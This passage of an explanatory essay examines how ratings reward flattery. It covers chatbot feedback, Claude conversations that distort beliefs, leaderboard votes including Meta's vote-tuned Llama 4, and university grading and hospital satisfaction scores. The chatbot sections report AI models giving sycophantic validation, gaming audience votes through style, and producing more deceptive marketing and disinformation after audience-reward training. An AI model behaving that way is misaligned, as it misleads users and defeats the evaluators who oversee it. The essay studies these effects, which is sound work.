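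Most visibly, the chatbot's tone became "more positive and bubbly". Its helpfulness and safety scores fell. When training weighted hearts too heavily, the chatbot repeatedly ended its replies with phrases such as "Bye! Sending Love!", apparently because people often use a heart to close a pleasant conversation. The prediction model also sometimes marked down justified refusals, which rarely receive hearts from users.

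Only about one reply in 1,000 receives a heart, and those replies are concentrated in a few areas such as bonding with the AI and personal writing. Training on hearts therefore lets a few reactions in emotional conversations influence how the chatbot talks to everyone. Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because they predict retention. New users whose proportion of hearts on the first day was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. This doesn't show that warmer replies made people return. The published results also cover only tone and don't report whether the chatbot agreed with false claims.

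Ratings of Claude come closer to testing for sycophancy. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, had language models classify 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 by whether they risked distorting the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. These categories cover more than sycophancy, including, for example, people who had Claude write all their messages to a romantic interest and sent them unchanged. But sycophantic validation was the most common reason that beliefs were at risk.

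A severe risk of distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried at least one kind of moderate or severe risk, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

The ratings came from a separate sample of over 500,000 interactions that users had given a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. For each of the three kinds of risk, conversations with a moderate or severe risk had a higher proportion of thumbs-up than average. The pattern was consistent across subjects, so it did not occur only because people rate personal conversations more favorably than technical ones.

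Ratings were lower when users recognised the harm. They were still above average in conversations where users had visibly adopted a false belief, but well below average where users had acted against their own values or adopted a judgement that wasn't really theirs, probably because many of these users expressed regret. This fits Gentzkow and Shapiro's point about the timing of feedback.

The ratings have two main weaknesses as evidence. Users choose whether to rate a conversation, and those who do may differ from those who don't. The ratings also lack a comparison answer, so we don't know how the same person would have rated a more candid reply. Users who come for validation may simply be easier to please. The share of risky conversations in the rated sample rose during the year, particularly after May 2025, but that could reflect a change in who left ratings.

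*Who's in Charge?* also tested whether a preference model used in training shares the users' bias. The researchers wrote 360 prompts that invited harmful deference, such as requests for Claude to confirm a dubious belief, and generated 32 answers to each. A preference model trained to value helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness then picked the best answer from larger and larger sets. The proportion of harmful picks did not change substantially. The preference model was therefore less biased than the raw thumbs ratings would suggest, but training on it would not have removed the problem. Because the prompts were artificial and the AI grader was inconsistent, the test could have missed a small effect in either direction.

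### Leaderboards based on votes

Companies also compete for ratings in public. On Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena and then Arena, a visitor asks a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for one. The site ranks models by these votes. Hiding the models' names keeps a company's brand from influencing the vote, but the style of an answer still can.

*Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) measured which traits go with winning votes. Its scale runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means a trait is unrelated to the vote.

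| Trait of the answer | Association with winning |
|---|---|
| More structured formatting | +0.17 |
| Longer | +0.16 |
| More factually correct | +0.11 |
| More confident | +0.10 |
| Ends with a follow-up question | −0.03 |
| Admits more limitations or uncertainty | −0.05 |
| More concise | −0.09 |

These associations are modest. If every pair contained one clearly better formatted answer, a score of 0.17 would mean that this answer won about 58% of the time. The preference for confidence over admitted uncertainty could still make a model more likely to bluff. Votes may also reward different habits than retention does. For example, a closing question might keep a conversation going, but it slightly lowers an answer's chance of winning a vote. In another dataset, Findeis and colleagues found that expert raters favoured longer answers somewhat less strongly than non-experts did.

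In April 2025, an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, tuned for these votes, ranked second on the leaderboard, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that when Meta released the public version, users noticed it lacked the expressive, emoji-filled style of the one they had voted for. The public version later ranked below several older models. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental model was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and announced stricter rules.

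LMArena also published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's contests. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), the model's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. The episode is good evidence that a company can win votes with a style it doesn't put in its product, but it is not evidence that the model won them by agreeing with voters.

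The leaderboard can correct its ranking for style. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes a correction for length and formatting, and Arena's *Sentiment Control* adds tone and emojis. The method estimates each model's quality and the effect of style together:

log-odds that A beats B = (quality of A − quality of B) + *w* × (style of A − style of B),

where *w* is the weight that voters give to style. Arena found that very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. If tone alone caused this, a very positive model that beat a neutral rival only 60% of the time would actually be the weaker of the two, and would win about 46% of votes if both had the same tone. With the fuller correction, the experimental Llama 4 and xAI's Grok 3 fell in the ranking, while the plainer Claude 3.7 rose. The correction may go too far if enthusiastic answers also tend to be better in ways the method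 doesn't measure.

Voters prefer very negative answers to neutral ones 54% of the time, probably because some ask a chatbot to make fun of them.

None of these corrections covers sycophancy, which is harder to measure than style. A program can count the emojis in any answer, but detecting sycophantic agreement requires checking whether the user is right. The best evidence that Arena's votes favour sycophancy is the margin that Bhattacharjee and colleagues found for invalid moral claims. It suggests a real bias in one kind of conversation, but on most subjects voters' preference for agreement was weak. Companies can also still train on the uncorrected votes, even if the ranking is corrected.

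### Models trained to win over a simulated audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested whether competing for an audience makes models deceptive. They had two small models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, write sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news stories. For each task, a model wrote two versions from the same source material. GPT-4o mini then played twenty people with different personal histories, who each commented on the two versions and chose one. They trained the model on the version that most of this audience preferred. In one form of training, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments.

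The abstract reports a 6.3% increase in sales alongside 14.0% more deceptive marketing, a 4.9% gain in votes alongside 22.3% more disinformation, and a 7.5% rise in engagement alongside 188.6% more disinformation. The first two pairs combine results from different training runs. The table shows matched results for training that included the comments. The gain is how far the trained model's win rate against its untrained version exceeded 50%.

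| Task | Model | Gain (percentage points) | False or misleading messages, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% → 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% → 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% → 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% → 5.5% |

Deception increased in five of the six cases, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. One pitch described a watch case as silicone, although the product description did not mention silicone. But most messages contained no detected deception before or after training, and Llama's social media posts became more accurate as they became more popular.

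It is also unclear whether the deception won over the audience. Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading with almost no gain in sales, so training may have made the model less accurate for some other reason. Training a model on randomly chosen pitches would help separate the two explanations.

El and Zou checked one result with real people, who preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches to the untrained model's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). Training made the pitches more appealing to people, but this result doesn't show that people reward deception. The proportion of misleading pitches rose by only about 0.3 percentage points, far too little to explain a preference 6 points above an even split, so most of the appeal must have come from something else, such as livelier writing.

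One language model played every member of the audience, so its particular biases could have affected all the results. The simulated audience also judged only the text. Buyers never received a watch case, found that it wasn't silicone, and returned it or warned other customers, and voters never saw a rival expose a false statement. The experiment therefore tests what competition rewards when nobody can check a claim and no seller has a reputation to lose.

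## University grades and student evaluations of teachers

Students at most universities rate their teachers at the end of each course, and where they can choose their courses, they can avoid teachers they expect to dislike. A teacher who wants good ratings and a full classroom therefore has a reason to mark generously. An A for ordinary work is a kind of flattery, but it also affects other people, because employers and graduate schools use grades to choose between applicants. Universities are a useful case because they record how students do in later courses, so researchers can check whether the teachers students liked best also taught them the most.

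### Two pressures on a teacher

Universities use student ratings when they decide whom to hire, promote or give tenure (a permanent post). At Harvard, professors could opt out of student evaluation until 2008, when the faculty made it compulsory. Claybaugh (2025), Harvard's dean of undergraduate education, reports in *Re-Centering Academics at Harvard College* that teaching assistants now fear low scores will hurt their job prospects, and that tenure-track professors fear they will not get tenure. Hospitals put similar pressure on doctors when they tie pay to patients' satisfaction scores.

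Enrolment matters more to departments. A popular course at Harvard guarantees teaching work for graduate students and strengthens the case for hiring another professor. Many other universities go further and allocate part of each department's budget by the number of students it teaches. Stuart Shieber, a computer scientist at Harvard, told its Faculty of Arts and Sciences that he gives many more A's than he used to, and that his enrolments would drop if he graded as he did even ten years ago.

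Claybaugh's office asked teachers whether they could give the grades students had earned. About half said they could not, and the rest said they could only with difficulty. The office chose people with particular responsibilities, such as running large introductory courses, so the proportions may differ among teachers in general.

### The long rise in grades

In *Where A Is Ordinary*, Rojstaczer and Healy (2012) collected records from American colleges and universities and found that A's rose from about 15% of letter grades in 1960 to 43% in 2008. Fortune (2026) reports that average grades at four-year public and nonprofit colleges rose by more than 16% between 1990 and 2020.

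Harvard's increase is steeper. Claybaugh reports that A's made up 24% of all grades in 2005, 40.3% in 2015 and 60.2% in 2025. Leaving out pass/fail courses raises the 2025 figure to about two-thirds. Rinard (2026) reports in *I Voted for the Cap on A's* that the share in philosophy rose from 30% to 66% in ten years.

Better work by students does not seem to fully explain the rise in grades. Harvard students did report studying more, at 6.30 hours a week outside class for each course in spring 2025, up from 5.55 hours ten years earlier. But nearly all the teachers in Claybaugh's survey thought that grades were out of line with the quality of the work, and some in the humanities had cut their reading lists. Denning, Eide and colleagues (2022) tested the explanation more directly in *Why Have College Completion Rates Increased?* At one public college that reused its final exams, students with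 the same scores on identical exams received higher grades in later years.

Average grades can also rise because students move to more lenient courses, even if every teacher's standards stay the same. Suppose half the students take a course in which 30% get A's and the other half take one in which 60% do, so 45% get A's overall. If half the students in the stricter course move to the more lenient one, and each teacher still gives A's to the same percentage, the overall share rises to 52.5%.

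Administrators can also push grades up. Universities want students to graduate, and some American states base part of public universities' funding on how many do. Denning and colleagues conclude that rising grades explain much of the increase in graduation rates since 1990. The desire to raise graduation rates can't explain much of the rise in grades at Harvard, where almost everyone graduates. But Harvard College spent about a decade urging teachers to remember students' stress and difficult circumstances, and Claybaugh believes many teachers responded by becoming more lenient.

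### Whether students rate good teaching highly

Grades are a poor guide to how much a teacher has taught, since the teacher usually awards them, and able students may seek out particular teachers. *Does Professor Quality Matter?* (Carrell and West, 2010) avoided both problems by studying the US Air Force Academy, which randomly assigns students to teachers in compulsory courses. The study used records for 10,534 students who attended between 2000 and 2007.

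All teachers of a course at the academy used the same syllabus and exams. In mathematics they also marked the exams together, with one professor marking every answer to question 1 and another marking question 2, so a lenient teacher could do little to raise their own class's grades. Every student then had to take further courses that built on the first one. Even students who had a poor calculus teacher went on to more calculus and several engineering courses, where their results showed how much they had learned.

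Teachers whose students did best in introductory calculus tended to get better ratings, but their students did worse in later courses. One calculus professor ranked last for students' later results, sixth for ratings and seventh for results in the introductory course. Students of less experienced teachers without doctorates did better in the introductory course and worse in later ones. Carrell and West point out that teachers saw each exam in advance and had to choose between preparing students for it and teaching things that would last.

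Because the marking was joint, this finding is about teaching and doesn't show that lenient marks lead to good ratings. Students gave higher ratings to teachers who raised the scores they could see at the time. The result is strongest in calculus. Across all the subjects studied, Carrell and West describe ratings as poor predictors of later performance, which is a weaker claim than saying the best-liked teachers do harm.

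*Evaluating students' evaluations of professors* (Braga, Paccagnella and Pellizzari, 2014) used the same approach at Bocconi University in Milan, where economics and business students were also randomly assigned to teachers in compulsory courses. Again, teachers whose students did better in later courses received lower ratings. In a 2011 version of the paper, Braga and colleagues estimated a large gap in later performance between students of the best and worst teachers, about 43% of a standard deviation. They explain the low ratings by arguing that students rate how pleasant a course was, and good teaching demands effort from students. Two other findings support this explanation. Ratings were lower in bad weather, and they matched teaching quality better in classes with many highly able students, who presumably find the effort less painful.

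Older studies were more favourable to ratings. They compared sections of the same course that had different teachers but a shared final exam, and a well-known 1981 review by Peter Cohen found a correlation of 0.43 between a section's ratings and its exam results. Uttl, White and Gonzalez (2017), in *Meta-analysis of faculty's teaching effectiveness*, showed that this figure depended heavily on very small studies, which can produce large correlations by chance and are more likely to be published when they do. With larger studies given proper weight, ratings explained at most 1% of the differences in learning, compared with the 18% implied by a correlation of 0.43.

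So ratings contain little information about learning, and in some settings higher ratings go with less learning. Students fill them in before taking the courses that would reveal what they had missed, so that evidence comes too late, as it can in Gentzkow and Shapiro's model.

### What lenient grading does to students

*Real Costs of Nominal Grade Inflation?* (Babcock, 2010) compared different offerings of the same course by the same teacher at the University of California, San Diego. It estimated that students would study about half as much in a class where the average expected grade was an A as in one where it was a C. The comparison holds the teacher and subject fixed, but students might also expect higher grades because that year's material was easier.

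*Easy A's, Less Pay* (Denning, Nesbit and colleagues, 2025) measured how leniently high school teachers in Los Angeles and Maryland graded, given their students' standardised test scores. Students whose teachers gave higher average grades later had lower test scores, were less likely to enrol in college and earned less. A teacher one standard deviation more lenient than average reduced students' combined lifetime earnings by an estimated $213,000 or so for each year of teaching. Spread over 100 students, that would be roughly $2,100 each, too little for any of them to notice.

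Teachers who were reluctant to fail students, by contrast, made them more likely to finish high school and did them little or no lasting harm. Praising adequate work as excellent therefore seems more damaging than passing a weak student.

### Whether ratings caused grade inflation

Even if lenient grades raise a teacher's ratings, that effect may not explain why grades have risen for decades. The effect is also hard to establish from ordinary records, because students who learned a lot may deserve high grades and have good reason to like the teacher.

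At Harvard the link looks weak. An internal analysis that Claybaugh cites found that grades only weakly predicted a course's rating, and workload didn't predict it at all. The Harvard Crimson's *More Work, Fewer Screens* (2026) reports something similar from about 130,000 evaluations. In courses offered in both fall 2023 and fall 2025, students said they spent about 20% more time on the course in the later term, yet the share of written comments with a negative tone stayed at about one in ten. But a teacher can assign more work and still give everyone an A. And when most grades are A's, there are few strict teachers to compare with the rest, so the data are weak evidence of how much strict grading would lower a teacher's ratings.

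Many teachers at Harvard believe that grades and workload determine their ratings. This belief is enough to make them more lenient, whether or not it is true.

To show that ratings drove the long rise in grades, we would need evidence that grades rose faster where or when ratings began to matter. The timing gives that theory little support. Peter Seldin's surveys found that the share of American liberal arts colleges using student ratings to assess teachers grew from 29% in 1973 to 68% in 1983. In Rojstaczer and Healy's data, average grades were roughly flat over much of that period, after a steep climb in the 1960s. At Harvard, grades have been rising for over a century. The share of A's there grew by 1.6 percentage points a year in the decade to 2015, which included the switch to compulsory evaluation, and by 2 points a year in the decade after. Ratings may have contributed, but so may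 competition for enrolment, remote teaching during the pandemic and the other causes described above.

### Limits on grades at Wellesley and Princeton

The clearest evidence that lower grades make teachers less popular comes from Wellesley, a women's college in Massachusetts. From 2004, average grades in its introductory and intermediate courses were not supposed to exceed a B+, unless the class was very small. Science and economics departments already graded below that level, so the limit mainly affected the humanities and the other social sciences. *The Effects of an Anti-Grade-Inflation Policy at Wellesley College* (Butcher, McEwan and Weerapana, 2014) compares how the two groups of departments changed. Any other college-wide change at that time, such as a stronger intake of students, would have affected both groups.

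Grades fell in the departments that had to comply. Students then rated their professors there lower and took fewer of their courses, and the number choosing to major in those subjects fell by about 30% relative to other subjects. Since the professors and subjects stayed mostly the same, the lower grades are the most likely cause of these changes. The limit also widened the gap in grades between Black and white students in those departments.

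The fall in majors could mean that the policy failed or that it removed a distortion. If generous grades had been drawing students into some subjects, a common limit on grades would send them back to the subjects they would otherwise have chosen. Butcher and colleagues' data can't show which distribution of majors served students better.

Princeton's faculty also voted for a limit in 2004, setting a target that fewer than 35% of grades in undergraduate courses be in the A range. The share fell from about 47% before the vote to about 40% five years later, and never reached the target. In 2014 a faculty committee recommended dropping the target, and the faculty agreed. The committee had found that students mistook it for a quota in each class and saw classmates as rivals for a fixed supply of A's. Applicants worried about it too, and no comparable university had followed Princeton's example.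 The committee also observed that grades had started to fall while the university was still debating the policy, and suggested that the discussion may have lowered grades more than the target did.

Fears that strict grading would damage graduates' careers seem exaggerated. In *A proposal for updating grading policies*, Harvard's Subcommittee on Grading (2026) said it knew of no evidence that limits on grades at Princeton or Wellesley had hurt their students in employment or admissions. But applicants choose a college before they can find this out, so a reputation for harsh grading can deter them even if it wouldn't hurt their careers.

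### Published medians at Cornell

Instead of limiting grades, Cornell's faculty voted in 1996 to publish the median grade of each course online and print it on students' transcripts. An employer could then see that an A meant little in a course where most students got one, which should have made easy courses less attractive.

Cornell started publishing median course grades online in 1998 but did not print them on transcripts until a decade later, and then only for new students. In the meantime, students could easily look up which courses were lenient, while most employers had no reason to check. Bar, Kadiyali and Zussman (2009), in *Grade Information and Grade Inflation*, found that students moved toward the lenient courses once the medians were online, though abler students did so less, and that this shift contributed significantly to a faster rise in Cornell's grades.

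This result depends on who used the information. Greater transparency helped students who wanted an easy grade find one. The effect might have been different if the people who rely on grades had received the information at the same time. However, according to Claybaugh, only the most dedicated students at Cornell and at Dartmouth, which also prints medians, responded by taking harder courses.

### Keeping ratings out of promotion decisions

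Another approach is to stop rewarding teachers for high ratings. In 2018 an arbitrator, William Kaplan, settled a long dispute between Ryerson University in Toronto (now Toronto Metropolitan University) and its faculty union. He ordered the university not to use student ratings to measure teaching effectiveness in decisions on promotion or tenure. Expert witnesses had presented evidence that ratings measure teaching poorly and are biased by factors such as a teacher's gender, race and accent. Kaplan accepted that students are a good source on their own experience of a course, so the university could still collect ratings for that purpose.

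The ruling removes one reason to grade leniently, but the competition for enrolment remains. There seems to be no study of whether grades at Ryerson fell after the ruling, so its effect on grade inflation is unknown. A university that gives up ratings also needs another way to identify bad teachers, and reviews by colleagues take time and have their own biases.

### Harvard's cap on A's

In May 2026 Harvard's faculty voted by 458 to 201 to limit A's in undergraduate courses from fall 2027. In a course with *N* undergraduates taking it for a letter grade, the teacher may award at most

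0.2*N* + 4

The limit on A's in each course is 20% of the class plus four, which allows 24 in a class of 100 and 6 in a class of 10. Grades of A-minus and below have no limit. Because of the extra four A's per course, the subcommittee expects about 34% of all grades to be A's, close to the 35% that The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) gives for 2012–13.

Harvard University (2026) lists its changes from earlier attempts elsewhere, including leaving A-minus grades uncapped and applying the same limit to every course. The uncapped A-minus should reduce competition between students, since everyone can still get a high grade. But a teacher could also give everyone in the class an A or an A-minus, so flattery could continue one grade lower.

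A companion measure, which passed by 498 to 157, changes what students gain from a lenient course. For honours and prizes, Harvard will stop using grade averages and rank students within each course. A student's percentile rank is

(*r* − 1) / (*n* − 1),

where *n* is the number of students and *r* is the student's position counting up from the lowest grade, with ties sharing the average position. The table applies this to a class of 100 in which everyone gets either an A or an A-minus.

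| Share of the class with an A | Percentile rank of an A | Percentile rank of an A-minus |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90 | 40 |
| 70% | 65 | 15 |
| 100% | 50 | – |

Under Harvard's ranking, an A in a course where everyone gets one counts as no more than a middling result, so students competing for honours lose their reason to seek out such courses. Teachers can also submit the scores behind the grades, which would distinguish students with the same letter grade. Cornell told students which courses were lenient, whereas Harvard's ranking removes much of the benefit of choosing them. But the ranks will not appear on transcripts, so a student who cares only about what employers see can still gain by finding easy A's.

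Teachers can avoid the cap by grading their course as satisfactory or unsatisfactory, in which case it doesn't count toward the ranking. The subcommittee considered letting them opt out and keep letter grades, but predicted that opting out would become the norm. Students would work hard in a few capped courses to secure a high rank and fill the rest of their timetable with uncapped ones. The uncapped courses would attract more students, which would put pressure on other teachers to opt out too.

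Before the vote, the Harvard physicist Schwartz (2026) argued in *An Improved Grade Cap Amendment* that the cap's formula would not solve the problem. One weakness is that small classes can award a larger share of A's. Ten courses of 10 students can award 60 A's in total, while one course of 100 can award only 24. The subcommittee expects the ranking to offset this, because a student in a small class risks a low rank for a single A-minus. Harvard Magazine's *Harvard Faculty Approve a Cap on A Grades* reports that 85% of respondents to a student association survey opposed the cap, and quotes a classics professor who fears "cut-throat competition" in classes that depend on collaboration.

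Grades began to fall well before the vote. *Harvard gives fewer As after report exposed massive grade inflation* (Bilger, 2026) reports that A's dropped from 60.2% of grades in 2024–25 to 53.4% in fall 2025, the term in which Claybaugh published her report. That is a large change for one term, and no rule required it. Princeton's grades also fell while its faculty debated what to do, so Harvard's drop may show that public criticism can make teachers stricter for a while. The subcommittee doubts that urging restraint works for long. At Yale, administrators circulated data on grades, hoping to influence teachers, but grades stayed high.

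There are no results from the cap yet, but Claybaugh has asked teachers to treat it as an absolute maximum from fall 2026, and some have changed how they assess students. The largest changes are in the arts. The Harvard Crimson's *As the Grade Cap Looms* (2026) found that 91% of students in theatre, dance and media courses got an A in the previous year. Peter Simpson, who teaches physical theatre at Harvard, now gives more weight to weekly writing, attendance and punctuality, because a student can see why a missed assignment led to a B. He worries about how to grade a brilliant performer who neglects those tasks. A limit on A's makes teachers distinguish between students, but they may use whichever criteria are easiest to defend.

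Rinard, a philosopher who voted for the cap, has tried to limit the competition it creates. Written exams on the main ideas of her course determine whether a student's grade falls in the A range. Anyone who masters the material can reach that range, so students can help each other prepare without hurting their own chances. Very difficult multiple-choice exams then determine whether the grade is an A or an A-minus.

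### Why strict grading needs a common rule

Supporters of the cap described grade inflation as a collective action problem, in which each person's sensible choice leaves everyone worse off. Scholars Strategy Network (2026) summarises a defence by two Harvard economists, who compared it to overfishing. A simple model with invented numbers shows how it works. Suppose that a course's enrolment depends on how its average grade compares with the average in rival courses:

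enrolment = 100 + 50 × (own average − rivals' average).

If every course has an average grade of 3.7 on the usual four-point scale, each gets 100 students. If only one teacher cuts her average to 3.4, she loses 15 students. A teacher who raises his to 3.8 gains 5, until the others do the same and every course is back at 100 students with higher grades. If all the teachers cut their averages to 3.4 together, nobody loses students. The two invented AI assistants in the earlier worked example were in the same position.

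Teachers without tenure risk the most by grading strictly on their own, because they have the most to fear from poor ratings or low enrollment. One professor told Claybaugh's office that they had felt able to grade honestly only after getting tenure. A grade cap protects these teachers because they can tell a disappointed student that the rule left them no choice.

A common limit on grades affects courses equally only if their grades were similar to begin with. Wellesley's limit applied to every department, but those that had graded most generously lost students to the rest. Harvard's cap will probably have a similar effect. Of the 152 courses that its theatre, music and visual arts departments taught in 2024–25, 150 would have exceeded the cap, while the subcommittee estimates that about 60% of courses across the college already comply.

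Competition can also shift to something the rule doesn't cover. The subcommittee concedes that students who can no longer shop for easy A's may look for courses with little work, though it considers even this progress.

Universities face the same problem with one another. A faculty can bind its own members by a vote, but no body sets grading rules for all American universities. Princeton acted largely alone when it tightened its grading in 2004, and it gave up ten years later. Harvard is better protected, partly because of its reputation and partly because it plans to explain its cap on transcripts. Its administrators consulted admissions deans at law and medical schools, who said that they already adjust for differences in grading and that a cap would make Harvard's grades more useful to them. A strict judgement harms the person judged much less when the people who rely on it know how strict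 it is.

Other universities may follow. The College Fix's *Yale proposal to cap A grades could pit students against each other* (2026) reports that Yale was considering its own cap by November. Princeton had not announced any plans by September, although most of its peers had taken some action, according to The Daily Princetonian's *While other schools weigh grading reforms, Princeton remains silent* (2026).

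## Patient satisfaction scores and prescribing in American hospitals

American hospitals ask patients to rate their care. In 2012 Medicare, the federal insurance programme that mainly covers people over 65, began basing a small part of its payments to hospitals on these ratings. Many doctors blamed this for the overuse of opioid painkillers, such as morphine and oxycodone, during an epidemic of addiction and overdose. The evidence supports only part of that complaint. Patients do give doctors lower ratings for refusing a request, but hospitals that prescribe fewer opioids get about the same scores as other hospitals.

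### What the two surveys ask

The company Press Ganey surveys patients on behalf of hospitals. In its emergency department survey, patients use a scale from 1 to 5 to rate their care overall and answer five questions about the doctor (Sharp, Johnson and colleagues, 2019, *What Are We Measuring?*). *Patient Age, Race and Emergency Department Treatment Area* (Lee, Altamirano and colleagues, 2020) reports that hospitals commonly use these scores to compare doctors. A 5 is known as a "topbox" score, and if a hospital counts only those, a 4 affects a doctor's result the same way as a 1.

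The federal survey, the Hospital Consumer Assessment of Healthcare Providers and Systems (HCAHPS), belongs to the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare. *The HCAHPS Survey, Pain Management, and Opioid Misuse* (Tefera and Lehrman, 2016), written by two CMS officials, explains how it works. Hospitals could join voluntarily in 2006, and from 2007 most general hospitals had to take part or lose some of their annual payment increase. CMS has published the scores since 2008. A random sample of adults who spent at least one night in the hospital receives the survey between two days and six weeks after they leave. The scores published in December 2015 drew on 3.1 million replies from nearly 4,200 hospitals.

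Until 2018, patients reported on the HCAHPS survey whether they had needed medicine for pain, and 73% said yes. Those patients then reported, on a scale from never to always, how often their pain was well controlled and how often staff did "everything they could" to help with it. Patients know better than anyone whether their pain stopped, but it is much harder for them to judge whether an opioid was a wise way to stop it, so the questions covered the drug's benefit but not its risks.

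HCAHPS compares hospitals, and its questions cover a hospital's doctors as a group. Tefera and Lehrman warn that the scores are unreliable for comparing wards or individual doctors unless each has many replies. Outpatients don't receive the survey, so it excludes most visits for a cough and every emergency patient who goes home the same day.

### How much money depended on the pain questions

In fiscal year 2016, Medicare's programme of payment by results affected 1.75% of a hospital's base payments. Patients' experience counted for 25% of the hospital's total score, and pain was one of eight equally weighted parts of that 25%. The share of base payments riding on pain was therefore

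1.75% × 25% × 1/8 ≈ 0.055%.

For a hospital with $100 million in base payments, about $55,000 depended on its pain score, the same amount as on how clean and quiet it was. The figure is approximate because hospitals compete for a shared pool of money, and a high scorer can earn back more than it put in. Even so, the amount is small, and CMS (2016) called the effect of the pain questions on a hospital's overall payment "negligible".

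The stakes could be much higher for a doctor. North, Crane and colleagues report in *Do primary care providers who prescribe more opioids have higher patient panel* that some primary care practices base 2% to 10% of pay on patient satisfaction, which is $5,000 to $25,000 a year for a doctor who earns $250,000. *The Cost of Satisfaction* (Fenton, Jerant and colleagues, 2012) notes that health plans also use satisfaction surveys to evaluate doctors and set their bonuses. Employers chose these arrangements, which usually covered satisfaction in general, so changing Medicare's formula would not necessarily end them.

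### What doctors believed about the scores

Time's *The Obamacare Quirk That Is Fueling the Opioid Epidemic* reports that by 2016 Senator Susan Collins of Maine, where the rate of overdose deaths had risen by 27.3% in a year, had called for an investigation into whether the surveys led to inappropriate prescriptions. The Society of Hospital Medicine's *SHM Submits Comments to CMS on OPPS Proposed Rule* described the surveys' questions about pain as a "perverse incentive", because doing "everything" staff could for pain includes giving opioids.

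Some doctors greatly overestimated the financial stakes. In interviews for *Clinical perspectives on hospitals' role in the opioid epidemic*, several clinicians named Medicare's payment policy as a cause of inappropriate prescribing. One hospital doctor said that a hospital "does not get paid" if an audit finds that it failed to control pain. No such rule existed, but believing in it gives a doctor the same reason to prescribe as a real rule would.

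Other doctors described pressure from their own employers. The American Medical Association's *Patient satisfaction surveys need to better address pain management* reports on a survey of Ohio doctors. One had faced consequences at work for withholding opioids, even from patients with many pages of records in the state's prescription database. In the same survey, 24% thought that asking patients about pain control might unintentionally drive addiction.

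Doctors were also responding to an older campaign against untreated pain. *Perioperative Pain Management and Opioid Stewardship* traces it to 2001, when the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, introduced pain standards. Nurses then had to record pain as a "fifth vital sign" alongside blood pressure, heart rate, breathing and temperature. The clinicians in the interviews blamed both this campaign and the payment policy, and their accounts don't show how much each contributed.

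There is also some evidence about doctors' behaviour, not just their beliefs. Fenton and colleagues cite research in which doctors whose pay depended more on patient satisfaction were more likely to order optional services, such as advanced scans for recent low back pain. Practices that link pay to satisfaction may differ in other ways, but the finding matters because the incentive applied to anything a patient might ask for, while most of the dispute concerned opioids.

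### How patients rate a refusal

Patients give lower ratings to doctors who turn down their requests. Medical Xpress' *Denying patient requests lowers physician ratings* (2017) describes a study by Anthony Jerant and colleagues at the University of California, Davis. When a doctor refused a referral, a laboratory test, a painkiller or another new drug, the patient's satisfaction was about 10 to 20 percentile points lower than when the doctor agreed. Patients who ask for something inappropriate may be harder to please in general, which could explain part of the gap. Ratings can also miss patients who switch to a more willing doctor after a refusal.

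Antibiotics are a good test because they do nothing for the viruses that cause most coughs and colds. A 2018 study by Kathryn Martinez and colleagues at the Cleveland Clinic, reported by Healthcare Dive, examined 8,437 video and telephone consultations with 85 doctors for respiratory infections. About 66% ended with an antibiotic. The visit got the highest rating from 91% of patients who received an antibiotic, 86% of those who received some other drug, and 72% of those who received no prescription.

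Judging by these figures, patients seem mainly to dislike leaving without a prescription. If the three groups of patients were otherwise alike, a doctor who gave antibiotics to two thirds of them and nothing to the rest would get top ratings from about 85% of patients. A doctor who never gave antibiotics but always prescribed something else, such as a cough medicine, would get them from 86%. Only a doctor who prescribed nothing would get far fewer top ratings. Doctors would then earn high ratings more for visibly responding to the complaint than for prescribing the wrong drug, although prescribing an unnecessary cough medicine is also a way of telling patients what they want to hear.

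Doctors may also misjudge what patients want. *Are Patient Views about Antibiotics Related to Clinician Perceptions, Management and Outcome?* studied outpatients with a cough in several countries. The odds of an antibiotic prescription were 12 times as high if the clinician thought the patient wanted one, but only about twice as high if the patient expected or hoped for one. 95% of patients were satisfied. Those who had hoped for an antibiotic were less satisfied if they didn't get it, but getting one made no difference to the other patients' satisfaction. Clinicians' guesses about which patients were satisfied were little better than chance. Some clinicians may have decided to prescribe first and only afterwards said that the patient wanted an antibiotic, which would exaggerate the effect of their beliefs.

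### Whether opioids raise scores

Lee and colleagues (2017) tested the charge about opioids directly, using insurance claims for surgical patients in Michigan. (This is not the Lee who wrote the emergency department study.) The sample was 31,481 patients at 47 hospitals, according to NEJM Journal Watch. The researchers sorted the hospitals into five groups by the amount of opioids they prescribed in the 30 days after discharge. The average HCAHPS pain score was 69.5 in the lowest-prescribing group and 69.1 in the highest, according to AJMC's *HCAHPS Pain Scores Not Associated With Opioid Prescribing After Surgery*.

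A weakness of the study is that the HCAHPS questions are about pain during the hospital stay, whereas the prescriptions were for use at home. Patients answer the survey after they leave, so a painful week at home could still affect their answers. But the study provides little information about drugs that nurses gave on the ward.

Jena, Goldman and Karaca-Mandic (2016) found a small link between hospitals' pain-control scores and opioid use in a national study of 623,957 hospital stays by Medicare patients at 2,512 hospitals. On average, 15.1% of patients started taking opioids within a week of leaving. The figure was 0.89 percentage points higher at hospitals at the 75th percentile for pain control than at those at the 25th, or about nine extra patients in 1,000. This matters for those patients because 42.5% of people with a prescription in the first week also filled one after 90 days. But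 opioid use differed between hospitals by far more than this, so pain scores can explain very little of the variation. Hospitals that treat pain well may also use more opioids for good reasons.

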